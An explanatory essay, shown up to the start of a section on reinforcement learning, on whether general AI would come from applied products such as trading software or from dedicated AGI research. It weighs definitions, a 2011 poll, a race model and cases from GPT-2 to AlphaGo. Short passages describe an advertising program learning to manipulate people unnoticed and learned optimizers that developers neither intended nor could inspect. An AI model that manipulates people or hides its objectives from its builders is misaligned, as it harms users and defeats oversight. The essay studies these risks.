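# Would general-purpose AI come from applied software or from dedicated AI research?

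## What the question asks

The first AI system able to do almost any kind of mental work could come from a project meant to build one, or from a project meant to build something useful, such as a translation service or a trading program, that produces a far more general system than planned. Systems that handle a wide range of tasks already exist, so the question is partly historical for them, but it is still a forecast for systems that match people in every kind of mental work.

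Suppose an investment firm wants software to trade shares. The first version reads only prices, which reveal little on their own, so the firm adds company accounts, then news, then patents and court filings, and trains a larger model on all of them. The program has to learn some chemistry to judge a battery maker's claims and some law to predict the outcome of a lawsuit. Later, an analyst asks it to draft a contract and repair a piece of code, and it does both well. The firm now owns a general system that nobody there meant to build.

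The case is invented, but the idea is not new. In *AI origin question*, on the forum LessWrong, hairyfigment (2015) listed eight possible origins of general AI, including a program to play the stock market. Development now also goes the other way, from general models to trading. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) test general models on quantitative trading and ten other fields, including chip design, biology and law.

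### Narrow systems, general-purpose AI and AGI

A narrow system does one kind of task well and little else. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* puts self-driving software in the same class, because the software could not make a valid chess move even if someone held a chessboard up to the car's camera.

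General-purpose AI performs well on a wide range of unrelated tasks without being rebuilt for each one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives examples such as producing text, images, video and audio, and operating a computer. Breadth is separate from skill. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser pointed out in September 2026 that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

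Artificial general intelligence (AGI) sets a higher bar, since the system must match people at virtually all cognitive work. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) finds no agreed definition, however, and notes that many definitions come from the companies that build the models. OpenAI's charter requires "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs reasoning tests for AI, would reserve the term for a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

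The leading models of late 2026 are general-purpose AI on any reasonable reading of the term. The business professor Ethan Mollick had early access to Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest public model. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes three tasks the model did without being rebuilt between them: it wrote six games for a tiny USB keyboard that had no public instructions, planned a business around the public agendas of 201 local governments, and reconstructed a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941.

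People disagree about whether any of these models is AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters when the company released GPT-6 Astra that they had entered "the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales doubted that Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, on a definition that covers only intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer.

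The test results do not settle it either. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% under the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning between steps. With the adapter, it also needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI because the games, unlike the real world, have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals.

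Ordinary office work has proved harder. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave six models the regular tasks of their own research organisation, Epoch AI, and marked the output as they would an employee's. The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but the researchers would have rejected or sent back every piece if a human had submitted it. Newer models also fell short of the employee standard, which none of the six in Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) met. On freelance projects, the best AI agent completes 15.8% to a professional standard, up from 2.5% less than a year earlier, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

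If general-purpose AI must be able to do virtually all cognitive work, the workplace tests should count most, and the models still fall short on them. It may be hard to say exactly when they meet that standard. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) finds no generally accepted empirical test for AGI.

### Aims, methods and money

The phrase "applied or research" combines three questions: what the builders were aiming for, where their methods came from, and who paid for the system and trained it.

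The trading firm shows how far the answers can diverge. It aimed at profit, may well have taken its learning method from a university group's published paper, and paid for the computers and ran the training itself. If so, the system is applied in its aim, academic in its method and commercial in its funding, and two people could agree on all of these facts yet disagree about whether it "came from research". A forecast that AGI will come from industry is a claim about money and computers, and it would be equally correct whether a company built AGI on purpose or by accident.

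Aim is more useful than methods or money for sorting projects here, because the idea under discussion is that general AI might arrive without anyone intending it. The builders of an applied project want to solve a particular practical problem and would stop once they had solved it. A dedicated research programme has the stated aim of building general-purpose AI or AGI. Aims are harder to observe than spending, though. Methods and money matter more for other purposes, such as regulation, where someone looking for a party to hold responsible would probably start with whoever trained the system.

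### Routes to a general system

In the story, the firm developed general-purpose AI as a by-product of an applied project, although nobody was aiming for it.

Suppose instead that the firm notices how well its program summarises court filings. It sells the summaries to lawyers, adds accounting, then programming, and deliberately keeps widening the product until it is general. This is the broadening route. It starts from the same narrow product as the by-product route, but the firm decides to make the system general before it becomes so. If the firm only discovers afterwards that the system is general, the system is a by-product, whatever the firm then does with it.

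In the assembly route, general ability comes from a network of programs that together can do work none of them can do alone. For example, one program reads the news, another prices risk, another places orders, and all of them exchange data with software at banks and law firms. Bank Underground's *The gathering swarm* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, considers AGI that emerges in this way and warns that benchmarks built for individual agents could miss it. Assembly describes where the ability lies, not whether anyone intended it, so the term also covers a network that engineers build by design.

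A dedicated research programme could grow out of the same firm if the founders spent their trading profits on a laboratory whose stated aim is AGI. The laboratory would be classified as dedicated research because of that aim, even though the money and perhaps some of the staff came from the firm.

### Hard cases

OpenAI sells Astra to ChatGPT subscribers and outside developers, as any software company might, but AGI is also one of its stated goals. It therefore counts as a dedicated research programme, because the definition depends on the stated aim. Asking whether it would stop once it had a product that sold is a less decisive test. OpenAI went on to train Astra in its largest run so far, with more than 100,000 graphics chips, but a company that wanted only a popular chatbot might also keep enlarging its model to stay ahead of rivals. Stated aims are also weak evidence when stating them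 helps to sell the product. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", Information Age reports.

Speech recognition is harder to classify. A speech recogniser has to choose between word sequences that sound alike. In the classic design, it picks the sequence *W* that maximises P(*A* | *W*) × P(*W*), where *A* is the recorded audio. The first term measures how well the words fit the sound. The second measures how likely anyone is to say those words, and a language model supplies it. Suppose a telephone company builds a language model for this job, and the model proves able to answer questions and write programs. This is the by-product route, because the company wanted good transcripts and would have stopped there. If a laboratory pursuing AGI then uses the same method to train a far larger model, its project is a dedicated research programme even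 though the technique came from applied work, because the definitions apply to projects rather than to the techniques they use.

A model's training task is easily confused with its builders' aim. Predicting the next word seems as narrow a task as playing chess. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom Musser interviewed, argues that it is special because doing it well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, and a system that has mastered it can handle an open-ended range of requests. The writer Robin Sloan, in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, finds the result surprising: landmark systems from the Perceptron to AlphaFold each served one purpose, and language models had a purpose too, yet they turned out to be general. Both remarks are about how learning works. They would support the by-product route only if the builders' aim had also been narrow,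 and that depends on how today's models came about.

Research aimed at general intelligence can also produce programs that only play games. According to a 1983 history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, quoted by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed they could isolate the principles of all intelligent behaviour in chess and then apply them elsewhere. A group with that aim is a dedicated research programme even if every program it finishes can only play chess. A studio that wants a decent opponent for its chess game is running an applied project, even though its program might be identical to the research group's.

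The table sets the answers side by side. In every row the builders' aim settles the classification.

| Case | Builders' aim | Source of the method | Who paid and trained | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company laboratory that sells its models | AGI, by its own statement | Its own and others' research | The company | Dedicated research programme |
| Telephone company's language model that proves general | Better transcripts | Speech recognition | The telephone company | By-product route |
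| AGI laboratory that borrows the language-model method | AGI | Speech recognition | The laboratory | Dedicated research programme |
| Research group that trains on games as practice | Principles behind all intelligence | Its own research | A university or a company | Dedicated research programme |
| Studio that builds a chess opponent | A game people enjoy | Anywhere | The studio | Applied project with a narrow system |

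### The 2011 poll

In January 2011 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, held a conference of philosophers, cognitive scientists and machine intelligence researchers. Sandberg and Bostrom polled the participants for *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) and collected 35 responses, a response rate of about 41%. They asked about "human-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks. This is close to AGI as defined above.

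One item asked what type of organisation would most likely develop such a machine first. Participants assigned a probability to each of six options: industry, academia, military or government, a small independent group or individual, an open source project, and "other". Industry, academia and the military drew the most support, with no statistically significant differences between the three. Participants may have thought them about equally likely, or the small sample may have hidden a preference. Participants' own fields made no significant difference to their answers.

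Participants could write in a source under "other". The entries included "accidentally produced from a narrow AI project" and the finance industry, but Sandberg and Bostrom give no count for either. The form could not have measured support for an accidental origin because it asked about organisations, not their aims. Someone who expected a company to produce AGI by accident could just as well have put the probability under industry. One participant noted that the categories also overlapped because government and military AI draws on industry and academia.

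Sandberg and Bostrom describe the exercise as an informal poll of a self-selected group and advise taking it "with a large grain of salt". They cite the small number of responses, visiting groups whose members probably shared views, the simple design and the limits of the questionnaire. Posting on a personal blog as Anders3 (2011), Sandberg wrote more bluntly in *When will we get our robot overlords?* that the study "doesn't prove anything in particular". The write-in answer does show that at least one participant in 2011 considered an accidental origin plausible enough to add to a form that had no box for it.

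## The argument that general AI could arise unintentionally

The participant who wrote "accidentally produced from a narrow AI project" on the 2011 form gave no reasons. Other people have, and their reasons come down to four premises:

1. Applied work has far more people and money than research on general AI.
2. Some practical problems demand broad competence of any program that is to solve them well.
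3. A strong enough search for good performance will find general methods where they help.
4. The builders need not notice.

The number of people involved matters because the other premises show only that general AI could arise by accident. A very large number of attempts would make that likely to happen before anyone built general AI on purpose.

### Two early versions

In 2015 hairyfigment asked how AGI might plausibly come about if no capable people were working on AI safety. Seven of the eight suggestions were ordinary products: the stock-market program, a better version of Siri (Apple's voice assistant), an artificial programmer, and programs to write Google text advertisements, write spam, make viral music videos, and search huge amounts of data for threats to national security. The eighth was uploads, or copies of human minds that run on computers.

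According to the post, the advertising, spam, trading and video programs all have goals that a programmer can state formally, and in the short term the way to reach those goals is to influence people. Training for clicks, for example, rewards anything the program learns about what people want, fear or fall for.

Brian Tomasik had reached a similar idea in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014, last updated 2019). As a computer science student, Tomasik had thought of AI programs as "just a bunch of hacks". Cognitive science changed that view, because the brain's mechanisms look just as simple up close and intelligence comes from their combination. Tomasik then found it plausible that broad AI could come from combining a lot of narrow work in the right way.

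The essay also sketches a path through personal assistants. In 2014, technology companies use AI for search, voice recognition and image classification. By 2035, assistants predict their users' wishes so well that people leave them on autopilot for mundane tasks. By 2065 they do most things as well as a human assistant, and by 2095 they are in effect copies of their owners. Nobody in the story decides to build AGI, because each generation of assistants only has to serve its users better than the last. Tomasik says the story could vary in hundreds of ways. Its dates now look much too late.

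This path may not be accidental. A company that sells an assistant for everything is already close to aiming at generality, which would make it a case of the broadening route. Tomasik also thinks that joining the parts is the hard step, since the system has to choose which ability to use in each situation. The essay therefore supports the claim that general AI could grow out of narrow work, but not that this would happen easily or without anyone trying.

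### More people and money in applied work

*Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, a forum discussion, compares rough estimates of the research effort going into dedicated AGI projects and into AI as a whole. It began after investors put $15 million into Vicarious, a start-up working on AGI. The opening post described a scenario in which this investment led to $450 million of similar projects over ten years, paying for about 1,500 person-years of basic AGI research. A commenter replied that AI as a whole had probably already received about 150,000 person-years of work, and that some 10,000 researchers were adding at least 10,000 more every year. The commenter thought private AGI projects might be more promising than academic ones, but hardly a hundred times more.

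These were guesses, but people inside AGI research described the same imbalance. *Toward the Starting Line* (2017) says that AGI research was not part of mainstream AI. Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, wrote that of tens of thousands of AI researchers, only a tiny number worked directly on AGI. Voss was one of the three people who coined the term "AGI" in 2002.

Another commenter in the forum discussion objected that a person-year of ordinary AI work and a person-year of AGI work differ greatly in their chance of producing a dangerous general system. A thousand engineers who tune spam filters may add nothing to that chance. The reply is that narrow work produces reusable techniques. A third participant mentioned a paper that had successfully applied one new method to both image understanding and sentence parsing. Applied work should therefore count for something,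 though nobody knows how much. Reusable techniques also support the view that general AI would come from dedicated research, because AGI researchers can use them too.

The premise that far more effort goes into applied software than into AGI research is also weaker than it was. Aguirre (2025) describes AI's change from a niche academic field into the core business strategy of many of the world's largest companies, and attributes the last several years of that change to general-purpose AI. Voss and Jovanović would not count most of these companies' AI spending as AGI research, because they require a clearly identified step in a detailed plan for AGI, and they say that generative AI research fails that test. A laboratory such as OpenAI does count if the test is its stated aim. There are surely still far more applied projects than AGI programmes, but the gap in funding has probably narrowed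 a great deal.

### Practical problems that need broad competence

Trading is the favourite example, and a commenter called Viliam explained why in a comment on hairyfigment's post. An advertising, spam or video program only has to tell an interesting story about nanotechnology, for example, while a trading program has to judge whether a company that claims to make it has a realistic project. Since the stock market contains companies of every kind, trading gives developers the greatest incentive to make a program general.

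*Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, quoted in the thread *But how likely are we to create a dangerous paperclipper...*, extends the point to corporate management, fraud detection and warfare, which "could plausibly make use of all the intelligence they can get". All three involve opponents, so skill that is good enough this year may not be next year.

Some tasks may be impossible to do well without general AI. Computer scientists call such tasks "AI-complete". Tomasik reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks reading with the comprehension of a ten-year-old is probably one of them. If so, a firm that wants software to understand contracts properly would have to solve general AI, even if it didn't set out to.

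People have often been wrong about which tasks these are, though. The early researchers who hoped that chess was one were mistaken, as Deep Blue showed. Driving is a more recent case. A participant in the arms-race discussion thought that AGI was more likely to come from a working driverless car than from an academic programme. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, however, points out that a self-driving car does not need general human-level intelligence. Others in the discussion agreed that a specific job needs only so much knowledge of the world. A car might learn its owner's habits, but it would have little use for a theory of the owner's finances. (Someone also observed that the driverless car had itself come out of an academic programme.)

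Customers may not want the extra breadth either. A commenter in the thread about accidental paperclippers argued that people want agents with limited jobs, and would rather combine the results themselves than own a car that guesses where they want to go and drives there.

One answer is that every job is connected to the wider world. A participant in the arms-race discussion predicted that someone will eventually realise that a car would give better service if it understood its passengers' broader concerns, and will act on that. This is a good reason to expect applied software to become more general as companies try to make it more useful. But those companies would be broadening their products on purpose, so the generality would not be unintentional.

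These objections are weaker against trading than against driving, because there is no point at which a trader is good enough. But *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* says that a trading program can improve either by drawing on more sources of knowledge or by getting faster, and a firm might well choose speed over breadth. Viliam also cautioned that having an incentive to solve a problem is not the same as having solved it.

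### Whether training finds general methods

Modern AI developers choose a measure of success without specifying how the system should do its job, and a training algorithm searches through possible settings of the model for ones that score well. General AI could therefore arise unintentionally if the search came across it, even if nobody understood general intelligence.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason why general AI might arise unintentionally. Suppose a program is trained to get through one particular maze. If the maze is long enough, a list of every turn takes up more space than a general procedure for solving any maze. Training that favours short programs might therefore produce a program that can solve any maze, even though it has only seen one. Hubinger and colleagues call a learned program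 like this, which itself searches for good actions, a mesa-optimizer.

Variety in the task strengthens the effect, and they offer a small model of why. Let *P* be the total effort that training can spend, and let *N* be the number of different situations the program will face, each of which needs its own way of acting. Training can spend some of its effort, *f(x)*, on building a program that does an amount *x* of searching whenever it runs. It spends the rest on tuning the program's behaviour for particular situations, and has to divide that among all *N* of them. The effort that benefits each situation is then

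(*P* − *f(x)*)/*N* + *x*.

The second term is not divided by *N*, because a program that can search does so anew in every situation. Suppose, purely for illustration, that *P* = 10,000 and *f(x)* = *x*². With two situations, the best choice is *x* = 1, and searching raises the total for each situation only from 5,000 to 5,000.5. With 200 situations, the best choice is *x* = 100, which puts the whole training effort into the ability to search and raises the total for each situation from the 50 that tuning alone would give to 100.

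Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, but *Institutional AI* (2026) repeats the idea in a stronger form. It says that the number of parameters needed to write every response directly into a model would grow exponentially as the model's surroundings became more varied.

The model supports the idea that training can produce a method that is general, but only within the range of situations the training covers. A program that can solve every maze, for example, still cannot draft a contract. The premise therefore needs an applied project with very broad training. A trading firm that trains its software on patents, court filings and news might qualify. Experiments would be needed to show whether skill learned on such material carries over to other work.

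There is also a good deal of evidence that optimisation finds simpler solutions than general intelligence. According to *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), systems built to maximise one measure tend to take shortcuts on everything the measure leaves out. Winning entries on Kaggle, a website that runs machine-learning contests, are often so specialised for the contest that nobody can use them on the real problem. People misjudge chess programs because a person must use general intelligence to learn to play chess well. A program need not have any, since its designers may have supplied the intelligence themselves.

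Voss and Jovanović call this the "Narrow AI Trap". Under pressure for quick results, engineers solve the problem with their own ingenuity instead of building a system that could solve it. A participant in the arms-race discussion who had a little industry experience described the same thing in applied machine-learning projects, where most of the work went into preparing the data for one task and was useless for any other.

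Hubinger and colleagues describe further limits. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at noughts and crosses, so training on that game need not produce anything cleverer. Training also moves in small steps, and may never reach a general method if half-finished versions perform badly. A penalty on running time favours ready-made rules over searching. This last limit counts against the trading example, because firms that trade in fractions of a second would be paying for programs that do not stop to search.

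The best reply is that shortcuts work only while the test stays the same. The Kaggle entries fail on the real problem, and a company whose product keeps failing has a reason to keep training it. *On the Measure of Intelligence* itself lists self-driving cars, household robots and personal assistants as fields that increasingly need flexibility. So the premise is weak for chess and most business software, but much stronger for work that is varied, keeps changing, and has too many parts for engineers to handle one by one.

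### Whether the builders would notice

As an applied system became more general, much of what it learned would look like success. Hairyfigment gave the example of an advertising program that became good at manipulation. Its makers would have no reason to be suspicious, because the program's job was to persuade people. Hubinger and colleagues raised the same possibility for search, warning that a system could come to run a powerful optimisation procedure that its programmers never intended. In 2019 they thought that even inspecting the system might not show whether this had happened, because researchers could see little of what happens inside a neural network and had no precise definition of an optimiser.

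In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik finds it absurd that a system could improve a great deal unnoticed, because developers "would live and breathe performance numbers". Companies also like to turn modest gains into products at once, before a competitor does, so the public would see a partly general system long before it became fully general.

However, performance numbers cover only what somebody decided to measure. The trading firm tracks its returns, which would not show that its program could now draft a contract. If the program's only possible actions are buying and selling, nobody will discover this ability by chance. A chatbot's users could discover it, because they will ask the chatbot for anything.

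Whether general AI arises unintentionally also depends on how gradually the ability appears. In the later essay *Artificial general intelligence as a continuation of existing software and societal trends*, Tomasik expects narrow AI to turn into AGI in many small steps. One example of such a step is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It could do some translation, summarising and question answering without special training for any of them, though it was still narrow in most other ways. Its developers noticed these abilities and reported them. If general ability usually comes in steps like this, developers get many chances to notice it, and those who notice it early and carry on are no longer creating it by accident. Small steps would therefore make the broadening route common and the by-product route rare.

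### If it can happen by mistake, someone could do it on purpose

In the first reply to hairyfigment's post, a user called Manfred argued that if people knew enough about AI to make any of the listed products generally intelligent "by mistake", they would know enough to make an AGI intentionally. Manfred therefore thought the most plausible origin of AGI was someone trying to create it.

Hairyfigment asked where that knowledge would have come from, and whether someone would have used it to make a lot of money before it was clear that it was sufficient for AGI. Manfred expected most of the work to be done like ordinary research, without a view to immediate gain, and thought that either academics or governments in an arms race would finish the job. Hairyfigment replied that the people trying to build AGI at the time seemed like "kooks", a few of whom had university posts but not much support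 from respectable colleagues, and that one of the commercial projects would be well under way before any credible attempt at AGI began.

This was mistaken as a description of 2015. Demis Hassabis gave a talk in San Francisco in August 2010 on how to build AGI, according to an article on the website of SPE, a society of petroleum engineers. He co-founded DeepMind the same year, and *The whole brain architecture approach* (2021) says the company has worked on AGI since then. By 2015, DeepMind had a single program that could learn to play dozens of Atari games. The 2021 paper also counts at least 72 AGI projects at the end of 2020 and says that many had started around 2015. Hairyfigment did concede that the list might be too influenced by present conditions.

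Manfred's argument also has a gap. It assumes that making something by mistake takes the same knowledge as making it on purpose, but training can produce things that nobody understands. The trading firm might have the right data, the right measure of success and a large enough model without knowing that this combination produces general intelligence. A dedicated team could copy the combination only if it knew which one to copy. However, such a team would be trying combinations for this purpose and testing each result for breadth, whereas the trading firm would have to be lucky. Even if both know enough, either might build general intelligence first.

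### The argument as a race

A simple model shows what the order depends on. Suppose that every project has a constant yearly rate of success at building AGI, and that no project affects any other. Let *A* be the sum of the rates of all the applied projects and *D* the sum for the dedicated programmes. The chance that nobody has succeeded by time *t* is e^(−(*A*+*D*)*t*). Multiplying this by *A*, the rate at which applied projects succeed, and adding up over all future times gives the chance that an applied project is first:

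∫₀^∞ *A* e^(−(*A*+*D*)*t*) d*t* = *A*/(*A* + *D*).

In words, it is the applied projects' share of the total rate. The numbers below are only illustrations, since nobody has measured any of these rates.

| Applied projects | Dedicated programmes | *A* | *D* | Chance that an applied project is first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, each at one in a million a year | Very little credible work | 0.01 | 0.001 | 91% |
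| 10,000, each at one in a million a year | Five, each at 5% a year | 0.01 | 0.25 | 3.8% |
| 50, each at one in a million a year | Five, each at 5% a year | 0.00005 | 0.25 | 0.02% |

The top row roughly matches hairyfigment's description. Each applied project is almost certain to fail, but there are so many that together they are ten times as likely to succeed in a given year as the dedicated programmes. The middle row is closer to Manfred's view. The applied projects are unchanged, but five serious dedicated programmes are enough to make them unlikely to succeed first. It would take 250,000 applied projects to equal the programmes' chances. The bottom row adds the possibility that only 50 applied projects can afford to train a large enough model, which would remove almost all the advantage of numbers.

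Most of the disagreement in 2015 was therefore about *D*, and *D* is unlikely to stay constant. In the top row, the average wait for the first success of either kind is 1/(*A* + *D*), or about 91 years. For the 91% to be right, dedicated research would have to remain negligible for most of a lifetime while AI kept improving. If it remains negligible for only ten years and the five serious programmes then start, the chance that an applied project is first falls from 91% to about 13%. Most of that 13% is the chance that an applied project succeeds during the first ten years.

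Encouraging results would probably draw much more money into deliberate AGI research. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) argued that if any group could make a convincing case that AGI was close, rich investors would be putting in far more money than they were. Tomasik expected companies and armed forces to invest massively in anything close to human intelligence. The encouraging results could also come from an applied project. If a trading program showed signs of general ability and its owners let the news out, somebody else would be more likely to build AGI on purpose before the firm built it by accident.

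The assumption that projects do not affect one another is also wrong, since the people working on them read the same papers. This matters less than it seems to, because if a new discovery makes every project ten times as likely to succeed, *A* and *D* both grow tenfold and the odds between them stay the same. Manfred's objection therefore works only if new knowledge helps people who want general AI more than people who do not. It probably does, because only the former will choose their data and tests with generality in mind. Hairyfigment's question about money supports the opposite conclusion, since a discovery may be profitable in advertising or trading years before anyone realises that it is a step towards AGI, and during those years it would mainly raise *A*.

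The model also assumes that projects never switch sides, but real companies do. A firm that switches to the broadening route drops out of *A* just when its chance of success has become much higher than one in a million.

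## When training for one task produces wider ability

In the story of the trading firm, a program built to predict share prices turned out to be able to draft contracts. That could only happen if training on one task produced skill at others, as it does in language models. Developers train them to guess the next word of a text, and they also learn to translate and do arithmetic. By contrast, AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, learned only Go.

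### Narrow objectives and narrow data

A training run can be narrow in its objective or in its data. The objective is the score the system is trained to improve, such as games won, profit made or words guessed correctly. The data are the examples the system learns from, and they are narrow if they all come from one domain.

Almost every training objective is narrow in the sense that it is a single number to improve. This is true of both AlphaGo and a language model, but they differ in how much of the world affects the number. The winner of a Go game depends only on what happens on the board, whereas almost anything people know may help predict what they will write next. An applied project with a very specific goal could therefore still produce wide ability if its data are broad and its score depends on understanding them.

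### What next-word prediction rewards

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The probability it gives to a whole text is all of these probabilities multiplied together, as *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners* (2025) sets out. Taking logarithms and averaging gives the loss, the number that training tries to lower:

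loss = −(1/*T*) Σ log₂ *p*(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁)

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the text and *w*ₜ is the token at position *t*. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits. A model that gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit on that token, and a probability of one eighth gives a loss of 3 bits.

Suppose the text reads "The recipe needs a dozen eggs. Ana has cracked five, so she still needs", and the next word is "seven". The table uses illustrative numbers to show how the loss on that word falls as a model learns more.

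| What the model has learned so far | Words it still treats as possible | Probability of "seven" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50,000, all equally likely | 0.002% | 15.6 bits |
| Grammar | 1,000 that can follow "she still needs" | 0.1% | 10.0 bits |
| That a number fits here | "One" to "twenty" | 5% | 4.3 bits |
| That a dozen is twelve | "One" to "eleven" | 9% | 3.5 bits |
| Subtraction | Almost certainly "seven" | 90% | 0.2 bits |

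The model can learn subtraction without anyone deciding to teach it, because training favours whatever lowers the loss. The reduction is tiny, though. If subtraction saves 3.3 bits on one word in every 10,000, the average loss falls by only about 0.0003 bits per word. A model is therefore likely to learn such skills late, and only if it is large and has a lot of text. The text must also contain many different subtraction problems, because otherwise the model could memorise the answers.

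Before GPT-2, most language models were trained on a single kind of text, such as novels or news articles, according to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million documents of many kinds, about 40 gigabytes of text. Some happened to contain translations, such as the French phrase "Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement" followed by its English meaning, "Patented without government warranty". Learning some French helps a model predict the English words, so the training favored learning French even though translation was not GPT-2's task. The textbook adds that a model trained this way may learn tasks that nobody yet knows about.

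However, a model can have a low loss and still be poor at useful work. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people with language models at this task and found that people did consistently worse than even fairly small models such as GPT-2-large. Yet researchers at the time considered language models worse than people at answering questions and writing code. The loss counts every token equally, so a model can presumably beat people by predicting common phrases and punctuation very well, even if it is poor at predicting the few words that take thought.

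### A model that read only product reviews

An experiment from before GPT-2 shows how much a model can learn from predicting a single kind of text. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a model on 82 million Amazon product reviews, only to predict the next byte, which in English is roughly one character. After about a month on four graphics chips, its loss was 1.12 bits per byte, equivalent on average to giving the correct byte a probability of 46%.

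The researchers then found that one of the model's 4,096 internal units tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. This unit alone classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096 units together. When the researchers held the unit at its positive value, the model wrote praise, and at the negative value it wrote mostly complaints. The reviews used to train the model were not labeled as positive or negative. It probably learned the distinction because pleased and angry customers choose different words.

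The model was much less impressive on other material. On Yelp reviews of businesses, a simple method that counts short sequences of words scored 95.6%, against the model's 95.2%. Radford and colleagues note that product reviews contain little about hospitality or atmosphere. The model also did poorly at judging whether two descriptions of pictures had similar meanings, because sentences like "A sea turtle is hunting for fish" were unlike anything in its training data. Training on narrow data had given the model a concept that nobody had built in, but the concept was tied to the subject of that data.

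(This was not an accident of applied work either. The team was studying how models represent meaning, and chose the reviews because they resembled the sentiment tests.)

### Translation, where the task is narrow and the knowledge is wide

Translators need to know a great deal about things other than language. To translate "The glass fell on the table and it broke" into French, a translator has to know which is more likely to break, because the pronoun is masculine if the glass broke and feminine if the table did.

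In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that translating any text as well as a human would require knowledge of many things, including people's motives, cultural references, sports and technical subjects. As translation software improves, developers will have strong incentives to give it more of this knowledge. But the task remains bounded, because the system takes in one piece of text and returns another. The system stays focused on translation because its developers trained it only to translate, which they could do without formally defining the task.

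Drexler's main evidence is Google's translation software. A single model with 278 million parameters, the same number Google used for one language pair, learned to translate 12 pairs and came reasonably close to the best single-pair models. Inside the model, sentences with the same meaning in different languages had similar representations. Training on translation therefore produced something more general than a list of matching phrases. Drexler suggests that larger systems of this type could in principle learn history, molecular biology and mathematics.

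By the definition of general-purpose AI used here, a system trained only to translate would be well informed but not general. If a user types a chemistry question in French, the system translates the question into English instead of answering it, however much chemistry it has learned. Translation also rewards understanding only where it affects the wording. A translator can put a faulty proof into perfect German without noticing the mistake, whereas a model trained to predict the next line of the proof does better if it can follow the argument.

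Engineers could probably turn a very knowledgeable translation program into a general system with much less work than starting from nothing, but they would have to choose to do it, which would be the broadening route. A language model needs less alteration because a user can describe almost any task, such as translating a sentence or finding the mistake in a proof, in the text the model is given to continue.

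Drexler uses translation to argue that broad knowledge can be safe in a bounded task. This is part of his wider argument that general ability can come from many such services together. He doesn't say how many tasks resemble translation, and he warns that similar understanding could create enormous risks in autonomous corporations that pursue profit without constraint. The trading program would be closer to those corporations than to a translator, because its objective is profit and its actions affect the world directly.

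### AlphaGo and AlphaFold

AlphaGo takes in a position on a Go board and returns a move. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely by playing against itself. There is always more to learn about Go, and a program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength, so training constantly pushed AlphaGo Zero to improve. It reached superhuman play but gained no wider ability.

This weakens the argument that competitive fields such as trading and warfare will push programs towards general intelligence. Competition rewards whatever raises the score, and in Go only more skill at Go does that. Clever rivals alone would therefore not be enough to make a trading program general.

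AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. It was so useful to biologists that two of its creators shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It was trained on large amounts of data to solve a hard problem, but the data were all about proteins and its output is a structure. A biologist cannot ask it to explain a disease or plan an experiment. DeepMind built both systems, so its interest in AGI did not make them general.

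*AGI is here (and I feel fine)* (Sloan, 2026) attributes the breadth of language models to the mechanism and scale of their training and to the "towering libraries of human writing" used in it. This is a writer's opinion, not a controlled comparison, but it fits the difference between GPT-2 and the review model, which had much the same objective but very different training text.

### Reinforcement learning on mathematics

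More recent experiments test a much narrower kind of training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, a checker scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Mathematics suits this method because software can check the final answer.

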